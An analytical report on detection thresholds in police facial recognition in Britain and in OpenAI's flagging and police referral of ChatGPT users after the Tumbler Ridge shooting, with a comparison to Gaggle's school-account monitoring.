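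NPL's data on ethnicity are inconclusive and don't contradict Cambridge's finding, though the two seem to conflict. NPL's software recognised 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men. On its own, that gap of 7.8 points, give or take about 5, would be significant. But it is the largest of 15 possible gaps between six combinations of sex and ethnicity, which makes a chance result more likely, and a test across all six found that differences this large could be due to chance. NPL also notes that more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest recognition rate.

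False alerts were rare in both tests. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified in Cambridge's experiment were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the participants. If false alerts were unrelated to race, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. In NPL's test at the same threshold, two of the 111 Black volunteers and none of the 168 white ones had a false alert, which is too few false alerts to show whether the rate differs by race.

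### The advice on lowering Essex's threshold

Cambridge's researchers suggested a threshold below 55, which would narrow the gap in recognition between groups but, according to NPL's results, widen the gap in false alerts. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 45 reduced the difference between the most and least recognised groups from about 8 points to 5. With the longest watchlist, it also raised the false-alert rate for Black women from 0.8% to 5.0%, while the rate for white women stayed at zero.

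Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), he also said that a threshold of 51 would increase identifications by 1.7%, but that the gain wasn't necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms.

The 1.7% is a share of the listed people who walk past, and the 0.23% is a share of everyone else. The 0.23% increase also applies only to NPL's list of 180,000 photographs. With a list of 2,300, it would be about 0.003%, or three more false alerts per 100,000 faces. After April 2026, the force had 49 alerts per 100,000 faces. If the software was finding between half and 89% of listed people, about 55 to 97 of them passed the cameras per 100,000 faces, and a threshold of 51 would have found one or two more. That is two or three false alerts for each extra person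 found, or up to about 11 using the force's earlier figures.

Whether two or three mistaken stops are acceptable depends on who is on the watchlist. They may be justified when police are trying to find a violent offender or a missing child, but hardly when they are looking for someone who has breached a minor court order.

### The Police National Database

The Police National Database combines records from all 43 forces in England and Wales and several other bodies. Officers have been able to search it by face since 2013, according to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. British police now make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, some of them in local databases.

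In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory describes testing the national database's software, made by Cognitec, on photographs of the same 401 volunteers. When the right person was among the 180,000 or so photographs searched, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But when the person isn't there and no threshold is set, the software still returns the most similar strangers.

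The second column of the next table gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns give the share that returned a false match when the person was absent.

| Threshold | Right person found | All | Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
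| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At 0.80, a search for an absent Black woman was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as a search for an absent white woman. A larger database would raise all the rates. With ten times as many photographs, the overall rate at 0.80 would rise from 2.7% to 1 − (1 − 0.027)^10, or about 24%. The real database is certainly larger than the test's, since Merseyside Police alone hold about 300,000 photographs overdue for deletion.

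In 2024, the police learned from NPL that the threshold then in use returned more false matches for some groups. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, an account of a later inspection, reports that the threshold was then raised, which reduced both false and correct matches. It also reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, and lowered the threshold again later that month in response to feedback from forces.

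The Home Office published NPL's findings on 5 December 2025 (APCC, 2025), more than a year after the reversal. Five days later, Liberty Investigates said in the headline of an article, cited in Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT Feb 2026* (2026), that forces had lobbied to use biased technology.

The forces' complaint about lost leads is plausible. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about seven correct matches in every 100, but the test used sharp, well-framed photographs. NPL warns that scores can change with image quality. If blurred security camera images score lower, the same increase could remove many more correct matches.

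### Can officers catch the false matches?

The police argue that a low threshold is safe because people check the results. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* explains that a trained operator compares the faces and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. In live recognition, an officer compares the images before anyone approaches the passer-by. If these checks work, a false match takes up a few minutes of an officer's time, while a missed match could leave a dangerous offender free.

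The checks are difficult because the software selects the strangers who look most like the suspect. An operator who can tell apart two people chosen at random may easily confuse the most similar pair among millions. Automation bias can make mistakes more likely, and the investigating officer already knows that the operator has called the faces a match.

A match therefore needs to be backed by further evidence. If one in ten people in crime images has a photograph in a database the size of NPL's, and the threshold is 0.80, then by Bayes' rule a match would be correct about 99% of the time for a white woman but only 53% of the time for a Black woman. An officer who saw the same score in both cases could not tell from the score alone that the second match was less reliable.

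Inspectors found that officers don't always look for evidence to corroborate a facial recognition match. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a November 2026 report by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. Biometric Update adds that investigators sometimes acted on uncorroborated matches, and that less experienced ones were more likely to request searches.

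The Home Office also surveyed 779 of the database's users. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. Only 13% of eligible users answered the survey, so the true shares may differ, but the inspectors' own findings are consistent with these results.

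At least one such error has led to an arrest. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. The software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Police might have cleared him by checking where he had been that day or by asking him before the arrest.

The inspectorate could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This is weak reassurance, because forces often kept too few records to show even how much the searches helped investigations. The published evidence is not enough to tell whether the decision to lower the threshold again was right.

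A rule requiring police to have evidence beyond a face match before arresting anyone would protect people better than another reminder to be careful. That evidence could be a phone record or testimony from a witness who had not seen the match.

### Why one threshold affects groups differently

A single threshold is equally fair to everyone only if pairs of different people score about the same in every group. If the software is worse at telling Black women apart, two different Black women will tend to score higher than two different white men, so more pairs of Black women will exceed the threshold and cause false alerts. On Corsight's scale, lowering the threshold by 3.5 points roughly doubles false alerts, so a group in which such pairs score seven points higher would have about four times as many.

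Who is on a watchlist also affects who is falsely matched, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnicity. A watchlist with many young Black men will produce more false alerts for young Black men in the crowd, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Essex Police don't routinely record the ethnic make-up of their watchlists, so they can't easily tell this effect from a fault in the software.

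NPL estimated the combined effect for searches that followed the national pattern of arrests. White men made up about 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the false top matches at a threshold of 0.70, while Asian men made up 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the false top matches. Unlike a real database, NPL's held equal numbers from each group, so the actual shares would differ.

Separate thresholds could even out false-match rates between groups with few missed matches. With Cognitec's software, a shared threshold of 0.80 gives false-match rates of 9.9% for Black women and zero for white men. Thresholds of 0.85 for Black women and 0.75 for white men would change those rates to 1.2% and 1.6%, and the software would still find 98.0% of the Black women and 99.3% of the white men who were in the database. Weighing the harm of a false match against the harm of a missed one also supports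 separate thresholds, because a score of 0.80 is weaker evidence of identity for a Black woman than for a white man.

If the police applied different thresholds to people by race and sex, that could itself be unlawful discrimination. The software would also have to guess an unknown suspect's ethnicity from a poor image. The police could avoid both problems by giving each custody photograph its own threshold. They could compare each photograph with thousands of strangers' faces and raise the threshold for any that matched too many. Nobody would have to classify anyone by race, but a photograph with a high threshold would also be harder to match to the right person.

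Raising one threshold for everybody until the false matches disappear also affects some groups more than others. At a threshold of 0.90, Cognitec's software made no false matches in the test, but it found 99% of Asian men and only 83% of Black men. Only better software can reduce false matches without missing more real ones.

### The planned law and the replacement software

Britain has no law written specifically for police facial recognition. The Home Office opened a ten-week consultation in December 2025 and, before the consultation closed, announced that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise from 10 to 50. It has since promised a law requiring deployments to be "intelligence-led and proportionate", according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. An independent body would be able to pause deployments, and forces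 would need evidence from independent tests that their software doesn't discriminate by age, sex or race. The policing minister said in October 2026 that the Police Reform Bill would contain the legal framework.

The value of that evidence will depend on the size of the tests. If false alerts affected 1.8% of Black participants and no white ones, as in NPL's test of Corsight, researchers would need about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fewer people, they could easily find no significant difference even if the software is biased. The law could avoid this by specifying the smallest difference a test must be able to detect.

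The government plans to replace the national database's software in 2027 with a product from the French company Idemia. It says independent testing found the new software highly accurate and free of bias. The police will need to set a new threshold for it, using images as poor as the ones they search with. The inspectorate wants the new system and mandatory training for its users in place by December 2027.

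## Threats of violence in ChatGPT and school accounts

OpenAI searches ChatGPT conversations for users who may be planning violence. Most people who mention killing to a chatbot are probably writing a story, asking about the news or venting anger, so reviewers have to judge intent from the text alone. OpenAI sets a higher threshold for telling the police about a user than for banning one, because a mistaken report may send armed police to the user's home, which is worse than losing an account.

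In February 2026, a person whose account OpenAI had banned eight months earlier killed eight people in Canada. The company had considered telling the police and decided against it.

### From conversation to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a chain of four steps:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, scan what users write and how they behave.
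2. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. Staff investigate the most worrying cases in more depth and rate the risk using set criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police.

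Most cases that lead to action end with a ban, which the user can appeal. To ban someone, a reviewer only has to decide whether the user broke OpenAI's rules, and the evidence is in the conversation. To refer someone to the police, a reviewer has to predict what the user will do next, which is much harder.

According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT steers people who write about harming themselves towards help, while human reviewers consider a police report when someone seems to threaten others. Suicidal conversations are also far more common than threatening ones. Platformer reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal intent, or about 1.2 million people when ChatGPT had 800 million users. The software can offer a helpline number freely because it does little harm to someone who doesn't need it.

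### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. OpenAI vice-president O'Leary (2026) later wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had also considered a police referral but "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

On 10 February 2026, the former user shot dead two family members at home, then five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. The B.C. government says the attack wounded 27 others. According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban eleven days later and reported that some OpenAI employees had urged the company to alert the authorities.

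O'Leary's letter of 26 February said that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer criteria if it discovered that account today. The letter also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

The first family sued in March (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not going to the police, and families filed seven more lawsuits a week later (Energeticcity.ca, 2026). *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the complaints filed on 2 September by thirty people who had been at the shooting. The province and the local school board sued on 21 September.

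The province's complaint alleges that OpenAI's reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold" (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It also asserts that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the killings (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI has not yet answered their substance (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

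In June 2025, the automated system flagged this account from among those of hundreds of millions of users, and the reviewers thought the conversations serious enough for a ban. A lower threshold for flagging would have made no difference at that point. The dispute is about the company's threshold for calling the police.

After the ban, the shooter kept using ChatGPT through a second account. Mother Jones reviewed material from the shooter's chat history and found repeated conversations about firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, as well as fantasies about mass shootings. Either the software didn't flag the conversations on the second account, or nobody connected them with the banned user. The ban may even have made the risk harder to see, because it closed the account that reviewers knew about.

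### What "imminent" rules out

The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right in June 2025 that no attack was imminent. As with sepsis alerts, whether a referral counts as a false positive depends on how long the prediction is given to come true. A referral in June 2025 would have been a false positive if violence had to follow within a month, but a true positive if the limit were a year.

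A rule that requires a threat to be imminent suits emergency calls, since officers can't guard a school for eight months. But it excludes the cases where police have the most time to do other things, such as talk to the family or check whether there are guns in the home.

OpenAI has also made the criteria more flexible, according to O'Leary's letter, because a user may pose a risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The company began revising them with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so probably before the killings. If the new criteria were already in force by then, rechecking the accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time.

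In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every ChatGPT message it had flagged over the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI said in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about 15 a week. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the post gave no figure for an earlier quarter and no breakdown by place or outcome. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much the looser criteria increased referrals, or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

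In one referral whose outcome is public, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described where he would wait for her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI and the local police arrested him, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). He pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation.

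The case supports having a referral system but is little help in deciding where to set the threshold. The man had named a target, a method and a date, so he would have met even strict criteria. He had also claimed to own several guns, which his lawyer later denied. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked, because he was arrested first.

OpenAI has also announced milder responses. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. No person needs to review the conversation first. Skipping human review seems reasonable for ending a chat, since a novelist who loses one can start another, but less reasonable for a pause that cuts off someone's work.

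Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In a test by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which did not cover violence, alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI said that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active.

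### Which error rates are missing

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains how the company finds and punishes violations but gives no measure of accuracy. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material, but not violence flags or police referrals. To judge the two thresholds, outsiders would need at least these figures:

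- how many accounts the software flags for violence, and how many of those flags reviewers dismiss
- how many banned users appeal, and how many get their accounts back
- how often reviewers recommend a referral and somebody overrules them
- how many referrals the police consider justified after investigating
- how many people commit serious violence after using ChatGPT without a referral, including those whom the software never flagged.

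The last is the hardest to collect, because OpenAI learns about most missed cases only if the police or a journalist finds the chats. The others should already be in the records of OpenAI or the police.

OpenAI has published more about another classifier, which it released in November 2026 to detect images of child sexual abuse. In early tests it flagged 48% fewer images while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be correct. But the actual precision can't be calculated from that comparison, and could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%.

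The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has promised to include "relevant data" but has not said whether that means error rates.

### A hypothetical service with 1.2 billion users

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Infobae's *OpenAI facturó USD 10.000 millones en tres meses* (2026). The example below uses that number, but its other figures are hypothetical and don't describe OpenAI's system.

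Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless user in 100,000 each week. Its specificity would be 99.999%, far higher than that of sepsis alerts or mammograms, but it would still produce 12,000 false positives a week. If one user in 10 million, or 120 people, were planning an attack and the software flagged 90% of them, 108 of the 12,108 flags would be true positives, a precision of 0.9%.

Reviewers could handle 12,000 flags a week. At 20 minutes each, the flags would take about 4,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the company could easily pay them. The police could not visit 12,000 people a week, and even if they could, they would find nothing at more than 99% of the addresses.

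The number of police visits therefore depends mostly on the reviewers. The table shows one week under three policies.

| Policy | Real cases referred | Harmless people referred | Precision of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The police receive every flag | 108 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| Loose referral threshold: reviewers refer 80% of real cases and 2% of harmless ones | 86 | 240 | 26% |
| Strict referral threshold: reviewers refer 40% of real cases and 0.1% of harmless ones | 43 | 12 | 78% |

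Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one refers 43 more real cases and 228 more harmless people, or about five harmless people for each real case. Many people might accept five needless police visits to reach one person planning a murder, but the number rises to about 53 for each attack prevented if only one in ten of those plans would have gone ahead and a visit would have stopped each of those.

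The result also depends on how rare real planners are. If there were 12 instead of 120, the loose threshold would still refer 240 harmless people but only about nine real planners, so its precision would fall from 26% to about 3.5%.

Both policies with reviewers produce more referrals than the 15 or so a week that OpenAI actually makes. Three explanations are consistent with a total of 200: real planners may be rarer than in the example, the software may flag fewer people, or OpenAI may set a stricter threshold for referrals.

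### School accounts and Gaggle

American schools have more experience with flags that reach the police. Gaggle sells software that scans what students write in their school accounts and alerts staff to signs of violence, self-harm and other problems. The best-known figures come from an Associated Press investigation published in August 2025, which used records that a school district in Lawrence, Kansas, released in response to a public records request.

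Gaggle alerted the Lawrence district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 alerts about homework. By that count, precision was a little over a third, about 40 times as high as for the hypothetical chatbot's flags.

The comparison favours Gaggle because the Lawrence district counted something much more common. An alert about a sad poem counts as correct if a counsellor thinks the student needs support, but an alert in the chatbot example is correct only if someone is planning an attack. By that standard, the district's precision would probably have been close to zero.

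For most of these students, the follow-up was presumably a conversation with a staff member. A school can reasonably accept two unnecessary conversations for each useful one, although students may stop writing honestly if they know adults are reading.

In Florida, the consequences were sometimes much harsher. The same investigation found that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County over four years led to 72 involuntary examinations under the Baker Act, a state law that lets the authorities hold people for a mental-health assessment. That is about one alert in seven. The figures don't show how many of those students were in danger. The examinations may have prevented some suicides, but they may also have frightened children who had only made a bad joke.

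The investigation also described a Florida girl who had joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's own software, not Gaggle, flagged it. Snapchat told the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours.

### When the law requires a referral

A 2023 Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. According to the Associated Press investigation, Gaggle's software there flagged a joke about killing Mexicans that a 13-year-old girl had written in reply to classmates who teased her about her tan. The police arrested her the same morning, and her mother said the girl spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the message as a chance to teach her.

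A teacher who knew the girl could have found out about the teasing in a few minutes. But under a law that covers "any" threat, the school has to report the message anyway, and the teasing can only affect what the police do afterwards. In the cost formula, the reviewer's rate of wrongful confirmations, f, rises towards 100% for anything worded as a threat, so review is no longer a reason to set a low flagging threshold. A school that has to report every threat should flag far fewer messages, or only those that are very likely to be serious.

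Mandatory reporting works better when reviewers don't have to predict anything. American law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. An abusive image is illegal whatever its owner does next, but a violent message may be part of a plan, a song lyric or a joke, and reviewers need to know the context to tell which.

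The B.C. government has called for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for serious safety concerns or credible risks. In February, Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation unless OpenAI changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. A duty to report "credible risks" would leave more to the reviewer's judgment than Tennessee's law does. It could also stop managers from overruling reviewers to protect the company's reputation, as managers allegedly did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

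Even a well-worded duty to report can encourage too many reports if companies are penalized only for missed cases. The province's lawsuit relies on a 1976 California decision, *Tarasoff*, about the responsibilities of a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened to kill someone. If courts extend that duty to chatbots, OpenAI could owe large damages for a missed case and nothing for a needless referral. Banks already file reports defensively for the same reason. A company required to report what it finds might also search less thoroughly, unless the law sets a minimum standard for searching.

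### Arguments for a lower referral threshold

The most obvious reason to refer more cases is how much harm a missed one could do. Eight deaths outweigh many awkward conversations with the police. OpenAI currently refers about 15 cases a week worldwide, so even a tenfold increase would give each country's police only a few more cases.

Police may also have information the company can't see, such as earlier calls to the same address or a firearms licence. A conversation that looks ambiguous to a reviewer in California might alarm an officer who has met the user. When the company requires strong evidence of planning before it refers anyone, that evidence has to come from the chat alone, even if police records might have supplied part of it.

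O'Leary's point about target, means and timing also supports a lower threshold. Someone planning an attack doesn't need to tell a chatbot everything, and may hide the plan after one ban. Criteria that depend on detailed confessions will mostly catch people who are careless or who want someone to stop them.

The privacy objection to sharing a conversation with the police is weaker once a reviewer has read it, because the intrusion has already happened. OpenAI's privacy policy for users outside Europe and the United States also allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware. The remaining harm comes from the police reading the conversation too, and from whatever they do next.

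### Arguments for a higher one

Police time is limited, so weak referrals leave less of it for strong ones. According to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*, YouTube's head of UK public policy argued that the platform removes too much hate speech to report every case. He was speaking to the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024. His argument rules out an extremely low threshold but not a moderately lower one, and few people propose that OpenAI report every violent message.

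A police visit can also go badly wrong, as when officers in Baltimore County handcuffed teenagers over a bag of crisps. Officers who expect a would-be mass murderer arrive ready to use force. The danger is greatest for mentally ill people, who may also be especially likely to tell a chatbot about violent thoughts.

More referrals to police could discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. A man frightened by his own anger may calm down after discussing it with the chatbot, or accept its suggestion to see a doctor. If he expects a police report, he may say nothing or use software that nobody monitors. Nobody knows how often this would happen, and the company's figures would not include the people who were deterred.

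Some users already object to the reviews themselves. *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (Konnath, 2026) reports a proposed class action alleging that outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. Addressing that complaint would require flagging fewer conversations or not scanning them at all. A higher referral threshold would not help, because reviewers would still read every flagged conversation.

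Some of the disagreement would shrink if referrals didn't all lead to the same police response. A specialist police unit could receive weaker cases, check its own records and close most of them without a visit, sending armed officers only when a threat is both credible and imminent. The harm of a false positive, D, would then be small for most referrals, and a lower threshold would be easier to defend. OpenAI has promised Canada a direct point of contact with Canadian police, which could make this possible, but only if the police have people to assess the referrals.

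### What one disaster can show about a threshold

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that OpenAI's old criteria for referring users to the police could miss a person who went on to kill. Any new criteria should catch such a case, and OpenAI says its current ones would. But referring every banned user to the police would catch it too, and the case doesn't show how many harmless people would be referred under the current criteria.

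Investigators also read the conversations knowing what happened later, which makes a question about guns look like preparation. In June 2025, reviewers saw that question alongside similar ones from other accounts, most of whose owners went on to harm nobody. Those accounts are the right comparison, but none of them is public.

Suppose OpenAI had banned 5,000 users (an invented number) whose conversations looked equally worrying, and exactly one of them later committed murder. The best estimate of the risk would be one in 5,000, but with only one event, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 200,000 to one in 900. Referring all such users would therefore mean between about 900 and 200,000 referrals for each killer. The true risk is probably lower than the estimate, because people chose to study this group only after one of its members had killed.

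A referral would not necessarily have prevented the attack either. The Southport killer had been referred three times to Prevent, a British programme meant to stop people becoming terrorists. The inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped, and that the failure lay in what happened after the authorities were warned. Whether Canadian police would have done better with a report in June 2025 depends on their powers and the evidence they already had, not on OpenAI's threshold.

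Assessing the case for a new threshold requires data on accounts whose users did not go on to commit violence. OpenAI could take a random sample of the users it banned for violence in 2025, add the Tumbler Ridge account, and ask reviewers who don't recognise that account to apply the old and new criteria. This would show how many more people the new criteria would refer to police. Police forces could then check, under strict privacy rules, how many people in the sample had later committed a violent crime. The reassessment that Canada's minister demanded would provide much of the data on additional referrals, if OpenAI published the results.

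British Columbia wants the court to make OpenAI hand over the shooter's conversations, which the company has refused to show the province, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026). The conversations could settle whether the reviewers had good reason to recommend a referral, but they can't show how many other users wrote much the same thing and never hurt anyone.
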